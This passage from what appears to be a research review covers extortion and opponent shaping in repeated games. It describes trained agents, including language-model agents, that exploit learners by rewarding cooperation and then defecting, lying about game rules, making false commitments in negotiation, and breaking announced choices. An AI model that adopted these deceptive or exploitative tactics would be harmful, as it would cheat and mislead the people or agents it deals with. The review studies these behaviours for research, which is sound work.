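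Extortion also made partners less willing to play with the same person again. Partners rated their willingness on a scale from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). Generous players received an average of 2.0, while extortioners who had been the only ones eligible for the bonus received 5.1.

### Power over the partner

Partners are less able to resist an extortioner who can replace them. In Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 167 students played in groups where one "double player" faced two "single players" in separate prisoner's dilemmas. In 29 of the 46 groups, a third single player waited and earned nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the active partners with the waiting player.

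The researchers called a double player an extortioner if that player cooperated at least 10% less than the single players and the less cooperative single player earned less than the more cooperative one. Only one of 17 double players was an extortioner when they could not replace partners, compared with 13 of 29 when they could.

| Double player with the power to replace partners | Double player's earnings per interaction | Single players' earnings per interaction |
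|---|---|---|
| Extortioner (13 groups) | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| Not an extortioner (16 groups) | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The payoff for mutual defection was 10 cents, so the extortioners' surplus over that payoff was about 2.8 times their partners', close to the factor of 3 that the computer programs used. These extortioners relied on the threat of replacement, which Press and Dyson's extortioner doesn't have. A single player who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer had a 51% chance of being replaced, while a more cooperative one had a 17% chance. A replaced player earned nothing for at least ten rounds, which is worse than mutual defection.

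The extortioners' five-cent advantage over other double players may overstate what they gained from extortion. The researchers classified players as extortioners afterwards rather than assigning them the role, and a double player with unusually compliant partners would have met the conditions more easily. Even the extortioners averaged less than the 30 cents that mutual cooperation pays, and more than half of the double players did not become extortioners.

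### Elected extortioners

People may also choose someone else to extort others on their behalf. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied this with 630 students in a game about preventing climate change. Each player started with €40 and could pay up to €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group's payments reached half of its starting money, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it.

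Some students played for themselves, in groups of six or 18. Others formed six "countries" of three, each with a representative who paid on its behalf. A computer chose the representatives for the first of three games, and the countries held elections before the second and third. The representatives voters kept after the first game had paid significantly less than those they removed. Selfish representatives, who paid less than half of their country's money, stayed selfish after re-election in 34 of 42 cases.

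Across all versions, the fair players made up for the selfish ones in 73 of 135 games, or 54%. This adds little evidence of successful extortion beyond the fact that 54% of groups reached the target, because a group with selfish members can reach the target only if the other members pay extra. The change over the three games is better evidence. Fair players increased their payments significantly, selfish players did not, and the share of groups reaching the target rose from 40% to 67%. In the groups of 18, however, there was no significant sign that fair players compensated for selfish ones.

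Fair players had much more to lose by resisting than players in the prisoner's dilemma do. Someone who has paid a fair share of €20 still has €20 left, but will keep only €2 on average if the group misses the target. Paying another €4 to cover for a selfish player leaves a certain €16 if that is enough to reach the target. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who resists can always secure the mutual-defection payoff.

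### Extortion that others can see

A human extortioner must also resist the temptation to defect completely once the partner is cooperating. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested whether it helps to let other players see how often the extortioner cooperates.

D'Arcangelo and colleagues used a trust game in which only Player 2 gains by defecting against a cooperator. Player 1 does best by cooperating as long as Player 2 cooperates with probability above one quarter. Player 2 can therefore try to cooperate just often enough to keep Player 1 cooperating. The researchers call this extortion if it earns Player 2 more than mutual cooperation would. It does not involve the fixed ratio of surpluses that defines extortion in the prisoner's dilemma.

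If Player 1 sees only Player 2's last move, such an arrangement is not an equilibrium. If Player 2 is supposed to cooperate half of the time, Player 1 can't tell whether a single defection is part of the arrangement or a breach of it. If Player 1 cooperates regardless, Player 2 does better by always defecting. If Player 1 can see how often Player 2 has cooperated, Player 1 can stop cooperating when that rate falls below some minimum, which gives Player 2 a reason to stay above it.

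The researchers randomly matched players in every round and gave Player 1 one of these two kinds of information. In one version of the game, people chose each move, and in the other they submitted a strategy for a computer to play.

| What Player 1 saw | Player 2s who earned more than mutual cooperation pays, choosing each move | The same, submitting a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2's last move | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
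| How often Player 2 had cooperated | 10 of 29 (34%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

When Player 1s could see the cooperation rate, all those whose strategy the researchers could classify tolerated some extortion. About a fifth accepted a rate of one quarter, which left them no better off than mutual defection. In the ultimatum game, by comparison, the share of people who accept the most unfavourable offers rarely exceeds 10%. Since the partners kept changing, a Player 1 who refused was unlikely to get better terms from the same person later.

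Many Player 2s tried to extort even when Player 1 saw only their last move. When submitting strategies, 48% chose to cooperate often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for Player 1, but not all the time. None of them earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation, because the Player 1s mostly played tit-for-tat.

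## How do trained shaping agents exploit naive learners?

An extortioner with a fixed strategy can keep most of the surplus, but it can't push a learner below the mutual-defection payoff. Trained shapers can, because they change their strategy while the learner is still adapting to it. They reward cooperation until the learner cooperates, then defect, and go back to rewarding cooperation before the learner has adapted to the defection. They learned this behaviour in training that rewarded them only for their own total score.

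### A game in which each move is a strategy

Lu and colleagues call their shaper M-FOS, after the title of their paper. They call the larger game in which it trains the "meta-game", and it runs as follows:

1. Both players start with random memory-one strategies, each with a fifth probability for the opening move.
2. They play an episode, which is an entire repeated prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS's score in that episode is its reward for one step of the meta-game.
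3. The naive learner takes one gradient step against the strategy that M-FOS has just used.
4. M-FOS reads the strategies that both players have just used and picks a complete new strategy for itself.
5. After 100 episodes the meta-game ends, and training adjusts M-FOS to raise the sum of its rewards.

If θ is M-FOS's strategy, φ the learner's and R the score that M-FOS gets from the pair, that sum is

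R(θ₁, φ₁) + R(θ₂, φ₂) + … + R(θ₁₀₀, φ₁₀₀)

M-FOS chooses every θ directly. It also influences every φ after the first, because each θ determines the direction of the learner's next step.

A shaper rewarded for a single episode would defect. Against a learner that cooperates at random half of the time, defecting earns as much as mutual cooperation would, but the learner soon stops cooperating and the shaper earns almost nothing in the remaining episodes. Over 100 episodes, a shaper does much better if it gives the learner a reason to cooperate and then takes as much as it can without destroying that reason. The shaper is trained to maximize its own total score, which doesn't include the learner's, so training neither rewards nor penalizes harm to the learner directly.

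Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS no model of the learner's update rule and no prior knowledge of extortion. They searched for good shapers with two general-purpose methods: PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates many candidate networks and keeps the best. *AI Finds A Way* notes that theorists had found extortion at most a decade earlier, so with slightly different timing a machine could have discovered it first. Garcia Segura and colleagues later used the same kind of training for their language-model shaper.

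### What happened to the naive learner

In the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used (0, −1, −2 and −3), cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Each player's rate of cooperation therefore follows from the two average scores:

cooperation rate = (own normalised score + 2 × the other's normalised score) / 3

The table applies this to their results. Early rounds of an episode count for slightly more than later ones, because the scores are discounted.

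| Naive learner's opponent | Opponent's score | Learner's score | Opponent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | 2% | 2% |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| M-FOS, trained with the genetic algorithm | −0.745 | −1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |

LOLA gets the learner to cooperate in most rounds but has to cooperate nearly as often itself. The PPO version of M-FOS gets the learner to cooperate in almost every round while cooperating in only 40% of rounds itself. In this game, a player who always cooperates needs the other to cooperate at least half of the time to earn as much as the −2 from mutual defection. M-FOS cooperates less often than that, so the learner earns less than −2.

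LOLA earned less than M-FOS even though it had access to the learner's exact update rule. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one step ahead.

### Living off the learner's lag

Lu and colleagues plotted M-FOS's strategies over a meta-game. M-FOS started with something like tit-for-tat and kept to it until the learner was cooperating. It then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and a defecting one, and the learner's strategy swung back and forth in response.

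The cycle works because the learner's gradient is always one episode out of date:

- While M-FOS plays extortion, the gradient points towards cooperation, and the learner becomes more cooperative.
- M-FOS then defects for an episode. The learner is still using the strategy it learned against extortion, so it cooperates and earns close to −3 while M-FOS earns close to 0.
- The learner's next step moves it away from cooperation, but a single step doesn't take it all the way to defection.
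- M-FOS returns to extortion, and the learner starts to move back.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how M-FOS mixed extortion with constant defection. If the learner cooperated in every round, it would average −1.57 against an extortioner with χ = 3 and −3 against a constant defector. Three episodes of extortion for every two of defection would give it an average of −2.14, matching the real learner's score. The shaper would average −0.43 with this mix, slightly more than the −0.51 that M-FOS earned against the real learner, which sometimes defected.

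To check that the lag was responsible, Lu and colleagues removed it by training M-FOS against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy in advance and used a thousand gradient steps to find the best response to it. Defecting on this opponent is pointless because it defects in the same episode. M-FOS's average fell to −0.71, and its strategy now forced a nearly linear relation between the two players' scores that favoured M-FOS. This is approximately ZD extortion, and −0.71 is what an extortioner with χ = 3 would earn from a full cooperator in this game. Meulemans and colleagues also found that ZD extortion closely approximates the policies their agents learned for shaping naive learners.

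The additional gain from alternating strategies therefore requires a learner that responds late.

### More than any fixed strategy can earn

No fixed strategy can earn more than −0.5 on average from an opponent that finds its best response. That opponent gets at least −2, because it could defect every round, and any outcome that gives it at least −2 gives the other player at most −0.5. Game theorists call the value of the best fixed commitment the Stackelberg value.

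M-FOS came within 0.01 of this value, even though its average includes the early episodes in which the learner wasn't yet cooperating. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with the original payoffs. The shaping agent scored −0.476 and −0.474 in their two runs, slightly more than any fixed strategy could earn, while the learner scored about −2.17.

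Theorists had already shown that a player can beat the Stackelberg value by steering a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) studies "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. In some games where the learner has three actions, the other player can earn more than the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. This is impossible if the learner has only two actions. A naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma chooses among whole strategies, so it has far more than two options.

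These learners are also "no-regret", which means that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always played the best single action in hindsight. This guarantee takes the other player's moves as given, so the other player can still choose those moves for their effect on the learner.

Steering can be hard to plan, however. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that no efficient algorithm can come close to the best sequence of moves in every game, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the player knows the learner's rule exactly. Their proof uses specially constructed games with many actions, so the result does little to protect a learner in a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma.

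A shaper can reach the limit without sudden changes of strategy. M-FOS can replace its whole strategy between episodes, but MeVa, the shaper introduced in *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023), changes its strategy only in small steps, as ordinary learners do. It learns to estimate the long-run value of any pair of strategies and moves in the direction that raises its own value. MeVa scored −0.55 against a naive learner, which scored −2.00. By the formula above, the learner cooperated in 97% of rounds and MeVa in 48%. MeVa earned almost as much as M-FOS, but the learner's average did not fall below the mutual-defection payoff.

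### Exploitation with nothing to share

Matching pennies separates exploitation of the learner's lag from extortion, because ZD extortion can't occur in this game. Each player picks heads or tails. One player takes a point from the other if the choices match and gives up a point if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no surplus to split. In equilibrium, both players choose at random and average 0.

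M-FOS averaged 0.20 against a naive learner, compared with 0.02 for LOLA. The learner moves towards the side that would have won more often against M-FOS's last strategy, and M-FOS anticipates this by changing sides first. LOLA instead moved towards random play, which protects it but earns nothing.

Cooijmans and colleagues found an error in how Lu and colleagues ran this game. The players have opposite goals, but some comparisons used a strategy trained for one role to play the other, which makes the results for another method, M-MAML, meaningless. The result against the naive learner is still valid, since Lee and colleagues got 0.19 when they ran the original code. MeVa did slightly better, with 0.24.

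Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, explain this kind of gain with a penalty kick. Suppose a goalkeeper leans towards the side that would have been better to cover in the past. A kicker who alternates between left and right can exploit this movement, whereas one who sticks to the equilibrium mixture gains nothing, because both dives are equally good against it. Under suitable conditions, the kicker's total gain grows at least in proportion to the goalkeeper's step size multiplied by the number of kicks, so a learner with a fixed step size can keep losing at a steady rate.

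In a game of this type, a no-regret learner's average loss per round must shrink towards zero. The other player's gain has no similar limit in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain or lose together. Random errors in the learner's records don't necessarily protect it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that alternating play can still be profitable when the steering player can't see the errors.

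### What M-FOS could see

M-FOS had several advantages in these experiments. After every episode of a matrix game, it received the learner's exact strategy, which a real opponent would have to infer from moves. The program also calculated expected scores directly from the two strategies instead of playing out rounds. This gave the learner an exact gradient, which made the learner strong but completely predictable.

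Lu and colleagues report the better of two training methods for each opponent, so their headline results combine two versions of M-FOS. Neither version pushed both opponents below −2, the score for mutual defection. The version trained with PPO pushed the naive learner down to −2.14, while the version trained with a genetic algorithm left it at −1.69. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm version scored −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but with PPO the two players scored −1.03 and −1.02, close to full cooperation.

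M-FOS also trained separately against each opponent, and its skill at exploiting naive learners did not carry over to another kind of learner in a later tournament by Lee and colleagues. In the tournament's game, mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 3. An M-FOS agent trained on naive learners scored 1.66 against a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's strategy from moves, and LOLA scored 1.53.

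### The role of memory

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) no longer showed the shaping agent the learner's strategy or used exact scores. Their agent, SHAPER, observes only the play, and the naive learner uses PPO to estimate its updates from sampled rounds.

SHAPER scored −0.1 a round against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, and the learner scored −2.8. Two naive learners playing each other scored −2.0 each. SHAPER's result fits a learner that always cooperated with an opponent that defected in nine rounds out of ten. Khan and colleagues call the behaviour extortion-like, but an extortioner in the strict sense could not leave a learner at −2.8. In the same test, M-FOS scored −0.6 and the learner scored −2.3. The learner used PPO, which limits how far each update can change its policy, so it may have been slower to stop cooperating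 than a learner with exact gradients.

A shaper that can't see the learner's strategy has to infer from past play how the learner is changing. Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. "History" covers earlier rounds of the current episode and lets an agent reward or punish particular moves. "Context" covers earlier episodes and shows how the learner has changed between them. M-FOS uses two networks to capture history and context, and retains only the last episode as context. SHAPER uses a single network whose memory persists across all the episodes with one learner.

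One experiment tested the role of context, the memory SHAPER keeps between episodes, by stopping the learner's updates after two episodes. A learner that has stopped adapting can no longer be shaped, so the best response is to defect. SHAPER switched to defection and averaged −0.8 to the learner's −2.0. A version whose memory was wiped between episodes kept playing as before and averaged only −1.25 to the learner's −1.75.

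In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, SHAPER won 0.5 a round and the version without context won nothing. With 100 rounds per episode, both won 0.5 a round. A long episode gives the shaper enough time to find out how the learner is currently playing, even if it remembers nothing from earlier episodes.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained a simpler shaper at about the same time as M-FOS. An inner loop lets the learners adapt to a fixed policy, and an outer loop then improves that policy. They tested the shaper with people as well as artificial learners and found that it could guide both towards outcomes its objective favoured. In Khan and colleagues' tests, this method scored −1.0 to the learner's −1.3 in the prisoner's dilemma and exactly 0 in matching pennies. A fixed policy can reward cooperation, as Press and Dyson's extortioner does, but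 it can't keep winning at matching pennies against a learner that keeps adapting.

### When a high score isn't evidence of shaping

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a three-by-three grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2 points. If both players take every coin they can, they average 0. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a naive learner, which scored −24.62. The learner increasingly picked up coins of its own colour, which is the cooperative choice. This was a stronger test than the matrix games because M-FOS had no access to the learner's parameters.

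Khan and colleagues found two problems with the Coin Game as a test of shaping. A shaper that has already learned to move around the grid can grab every coin before a new learner reaches any. The learner then gets no reward to learn from, and the shaper scores well without influencing what the learner does. They also found that the Good Shepherd method did about as well as SHAPER despite having no memory, because an agent can often infer what has just happened from the positions of the players and coins. They recommend checking that a new learner can still learn when it plays against an experienced opponent.

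Lee and colleagues' results add another reason for caution about treating a lopsided score as evidence of shaping. In the Coin Game, an agent that they had trained to shape outscored a naive learner by 0.230 to −0.216 a step. But its learning rule had turned into an ordinary one that raised its own reward, with no sign of shaping, so it won by being the better learner. In the same study, the original M-FOS code produced an even more lopsided result than Lu and colleagues had reported, averaging 70.89 to −75.00 over three runs.

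In a larger grid game that Khan and colleagues studied, shaping helped both players. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when two agents interact, each agent's mix of coins determines how likely it is to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. When SHAPER played with a naive learner, SHAPER earned 22.44 and the learner earned 21.49. SHAPER began by collecting most of the coins, especially the defect coins, so the learner was left with mainly cooperate coins and found that collecting them brought reward. As in the other games, SHAPER was trained only to increase its own score, which can lead to exploitation or mutual benefit depending on what the game rewards.

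### A learning rule that exploits from experience alone

M-FOS and SHAPER are neural networks whose way of adapting to an opponent is hidden in their weights. Lee and colleagues instead trained a separate learning rule, DUOS, which changes an agent's strategy after each match much as the gradient rule changes a naive learner's. DUOS works as follows:

1. The agent plays a match of 20 rounds with its current strategy.
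2. For the opening move and each of the four possible previous outcomes, it records how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, its own probability of cooperating and its average reward.
3. A small network, which also remembers earlier matches, converts these figures into a change in the agent's odds of cooperating in each situation.
4. The agent applies the changes and plays the next match.

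Lee and colleagues trained the network to maximise the agent's reward over lifetimes of 100 matches, then froze it. In the first stage of training, the agent faced naive learners in 40% of lifetimes, copies of itself in another 40%, and, in the rest, opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

They then compared several shapers against the same naive learner over 50 matches, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

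| Method | Its score | Learner's score | Information about the learner's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | Observed moves only |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | Exact strategy after each match |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | Observed moves only |
| M-FOS without the learner's strategy | 3.13 | 1.83 | Observed moves only |
| LOLA with an estimated opponent | 2.90 | 2.60 | Estimate from observed moves |

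Only DUOS pushed the learner below the mutual-defection payoff of 1. M-FOS did considerably worse when it had to rely on observed moves, which suggests that much of its success came from access to the learner's strategy, although the two versions also differ in design. SHAPER may be capable of a better result, because Lee and colleagues' reproduction of it fell slightly short of the standard they had set.

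The naive learner had better information than DUOS. It received DUOS's exact strategy after every match and calculated its gradient without error. It also took larger steps than any learner DUOS had faced in training. DUOS still exploited it, because the learner used the information only to respond to the last match.

At the start, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds. In the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. DUOS earned 4.39 in that match, and the cooperation rates imply that the learner earned about 0.56. DUOS's score was just above 4.33, the most a fixed strategy can earn against a best-responding opponent with these payoffs.

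To test whether DUOS's final strategy alone could have produced this result, Lee and colleagues replayed each lifetime with that strategy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds by the end, and DUOS averaged 1.42 over the lifetime instead of 3.96. The learner's score rose from 0.90 to 1.15. DUOS's gains therefore came from the order in which it used its strategies. This is clearer evidence of shaping than a high score, which an agent might also get by learning faster or by depriving its opponent of rewards.

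The control doesn't show that every fixed strategy would have done badly. Once the learner has fully adapted, an extortioner with χ = 5 earns 3.94 and the learner earns 1.59. DUOS's lifetime average was only slightly higher than the extortioner's payoff, but its learner earned much less than 1.59.

DUOS received no information about the learner's payoffs or algorithm during its matches, but it had trained extensively against naive learners playing the same game. It therefore doesn't show that a shaper can exploit a learner it knows nothing about. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved that a player can't steer a no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome if it knows only that the learner is no-regret. The player needs further information about the learner's payoffs or algorithm.

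Lee and colleagues trained a separate rule for each game, but they also tried the prisoner's dilemma rule in Stag Hunt without retraining it. Two players who both hunt stag earn 4 each. If one hunts hare while the other hunts stag, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter earns nothing. With the prisoner's dilemma rule, DUOS outscored the naive learner by 3.36 to 2.49, but both would have earned more if they had both hunted stag. M-FOS, which had trained on Stag Hunt itself, earned 3.93 and its learner 3.94.

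## Can language-model agents exploit one another this way?

Language-model agents can exploit one another this way, at least when both are small and one is still in training. In the experiment by Garcia Segura and colleagues, the learner ended up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. Experiments with larger models also produce lopsided scores, but in most of them the losing model wasn't learning.

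A language model can learn through training, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It can also adapt to the record of past play in its prompt while its weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. A shaper could exploit either kind of learning. A model that does neither can't be shaped, though it can still lose to a better player.

### Two copies of one small model

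Garcia Segura and colleagues call their method ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it. In each round, a player received a prompt with the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and answered with a single token (the unit of text a language model produces), such as "C" or "D". A player that gave any other answer received a penalty.

The learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode to raise its score in that episode. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to raise its total over all five. These five episodes, with a learner update after each, formed a much shorter version of the meta-game in which M-FOS trained. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the first episode of the five. The counts showed how the learner's play was changing, but the shaper never saw the learner's weights.

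After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average scores per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

These scores measure how the pairs played after training. M-FOS's scores are averages over a learner's whole training, so the two are not directly comparable.

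In Chicken, each player swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, they earn 2 each, and if both go straight, they lose 5 each. If only one goes straight, that player earns 3 and the other earns 1. When two naive learners play, one ends up swerving and the other going straight, and the roles vary from run to run. The shaper won by committing first. It stopped swerving early in training, after which the learner did best by swerving, which earned it 1 point instead of −5.

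In matching pennies, the learner could have averaged a payoff of 0 by choosing at random, but it lost more than 99% of rounds. It saw only the previous round's moves, so those moves must have almost completely determined its next choice, which the shaper had learned to predict.

### Steered, or no longer exploring?

The result in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to explain, because the learner could have averaged at least 1 by always defecting. The scores of 3.96 for the shaper and 0.10 for the learner imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%.

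Both players were fairly cooperative at the start of training. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

The last phase shouldn't work against a learner that adapts to raise its own score. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, no fixed strategy can average more than 3.67 against an opponent that finds its best response. M-FOS had to alternate between strategies to come close to the corresponding limit in its own game. ShapeLLM's shaper didn't have to get its learner to cooperate again, because the learner kept cooperating.

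A likely reason is that the learner had stopped exploring. A player trained by reinforcement learning must sometimes defect to learn that defecting earns more. By the end, this learner defected at most about once in 200 rounds, and each of its updates used 100 rounds. Most updates would therefore have contained no defections, and so no evidence of the higher reward.

But the learner was capable of learning to defect, since two naive copies of the model, with the same prompts and learning settings, both did. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested learners with different starting policies, which they produced by changing the letters that stood for the two moves. With "H" for cooperation and "K" for defection, the untrained model cooperated after mutual cooperation with probability 0.89. With "I" and "X", the probability was 0.21. They searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for those that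 gave cooperation rates closest to three targets, and trained a shaper against each resulting learner.

| Learner's approximate initial cooperation | Shaper's final score | Learner's final score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

The learner that began by mostly defecting ended up cooperating in almost every round, so its training must have taught it to cooperate. Shapers also kept cooperating for longer when they faced less cooperative learners. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, in which the shaper rewarded cooperation until the learner had almost stopped trying anything else, and then withdrew the reward.

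In one variant, the shaper could have exploited the learner without any steering, if it tried defection and the learner never did. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both players began with mutual cooperation in about 99% of rounds, and in some runs their play never changed. The researchers then added a temporary bonus for varied play, which the paper lists among the shaper's training settings. With the bonus, the shaper scored 3.99 and the learner 0.02.

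A more direct test would freeze the shaper, make the learner defect occasionally, and continue training the learner. If the learner's score recovered to 1, it had kept cooperating because it wasn't exploring. Garcia Segura and colleagues report no such test and evaluated only pairs that had trained together. M-FOS, by contrast, started again with a new learner in every meta-game. A ShapeLLM shaper that has come to cooperate in only 3% of rounds may no longer be able to get a new learner to cooperate.

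### What the controls rule out

In one control, a naive learner received a running count of outcomes like the shaper's, but only for the current episode. Both players still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone doesn't produce exploitation. In Chicken, the better-informed player got its preferred outcome in 80% of runs, but this was due to a favourable starting point. When the researchers changed the letters for the other player's moves, the better-informed player got the worse outcome every time. A shaper trained against a learner with those same letters still won.

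Garcia Segura and colleagues also removed the shaper's memory in the version presented at ICLR 2026, according to an online summary of the paper. Shaping failed in the prisoner's dilemma even when they removed only the record of earlier episodes. Training the shaper over several of the learner's updates is therefore not enough either, if the shaper has no record of how the learner has changed.

The reported controls do not show how much the shaper's slow pace contributed, because none of them gave a naive learner the same slow settings. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper had a tenth of the learner's learning rate and updated a fifth as often. The slowly evolving hosts described earlier gained from a similar difference in speed. Slowness alone could plausibly decide a game of Chicken, where the player who holds out longer wins. It is a weaker explanation in the prisoner's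 dilemma, because a slow naive learner would still move towards defection, and a faster one would get there first.

The researchers also tuned the shaper's settings for each game and opponent, because results under the default settings varied widely between runs. An attacker with only one attempt might do worse. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When it presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the learner 0.53.

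The main experiments used one small model and games with two players and two moves. The conference version adds a check with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The learner also answered in one token, which left it no room to reason before it moved. Its prompt contained the payoffs and the fact that it had just cooperated with a defector, so a more capable model with room to reason might have noticed that it should defect.

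### Steering a learner towards cooperation

The same method can help the learner. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, and the average payoff per player over all runs was 1.30. With a shaper present, both players averaged 3.96, close to the maximum of 4.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper a payoff of 6 instead of 3, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. Every run then reached mutual cooperation, and the learner averaged 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well. It made cooperation the shaper's better move whatever the learner did, so the learner's best response was to defect.

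Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, steered a learner in a game where the players talk to each other. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about three times the size of gemma-2-2b-it. In the game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, propose how many coins to take, and then see each other's hands. Their combined score is highest if they tell the truth about their hands and give the coins to the player with the winning hand.

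The researchers first trained an agent with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method descended from LOLA. The method reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent's own recent results have been good, and discourages them when those results have been bad. The researchers then froze the agent and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner could not exploit the agent and learned to cooperate with it. Like Press and Dyson's extortioner, the agent influenced the learner's weight updates by playing a fixed strategy to which cooperation was the best response, but it aimed for a fairer outcome.

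Advantage Alignment agents take some advantage of players who cooperate unconditionally. Against agents trained to maximise the pair's total score, they averaged 44.9 a round, while their partners averaged 37.1. The method was also unstable, and two of eight training runs produced greedy agents instead.

### Outplaying a model that does not learn

Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, with its weights frozen and its reasoning effort set to low. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to score higher in Trust-and-Split by exploiting the larger model. In some rounds, the Qwen agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern.

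In this experiment the exploiter was itself a naive learner. Its opponent really was fixed, so ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to find the opponent's weaknesses.

An exploiter can find such weaknesses without changing any weights. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search that repeatedly rewrote an attacker's prompt and kept the versions that earned the most. In one of their games, two players bargain over 100 points, and each has a private cost of 30. A deal leaves 40 points of profit to share, and without one both players get nothing.

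| Target model | Attacker's profit before the search | After the search | Most the target can have averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 0.90 |

The last column is 40 minus the attacker's profit. Five of the six targets would have done better to refuse every deal. The attackers discovered tactics such as false commitments without being instructed to use them. But each of the 20 test negotiations was independent, and the attacker improved between negotiations while the target models stayed fixed.

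A model can also lose to opponents that nobody has optimised. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents split a restaurant bill equally in each of ten rounds. An agent always earns more by ordering an expensive meal, whatever the others order, but everyone earns 3 if all order cheaply and only 2 if all order expensively. Before ordering, the agents announced what they would choose, but they were free to order something else.

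A single Llama 4 Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it averaged 0.02, while the others averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order cheaply when the others announced that they would, but the others ordered expensively despite their announcements. The gap appeared in the first round, before the other agents could have influenced how Llama adapted. It came from a difference in how the models treated promises. Llama's losses were larger when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

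### Influencing a model that adapts in context

An exploiter can shape a model through its prompt only if the model responds to past play and the exploiter plans for that response. Current evidence is mixed on whether language models do either.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiate as buyer and seller 20 times in a row, with the earlier negotiations in their prompts. They tried 49 combinations of instructions, including instructions to be "cunning" or to care about fairness. An exploiter can shape an agent through past negotiations only if the agent responds to them, but in most cases an agent's results in the last five negotiations were about the same as in the first five.

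Models adapt quickly in some other settings. Shi and colleagues found that when all five agents in the restaurant game were Claude Opus 4.6, the agents broke 100% of their announcements in the first round and 6% in the second. The behaviour of other agents can therefore change a model's play within a few rounds, though no agent in that experiment was trained to exploit the change.

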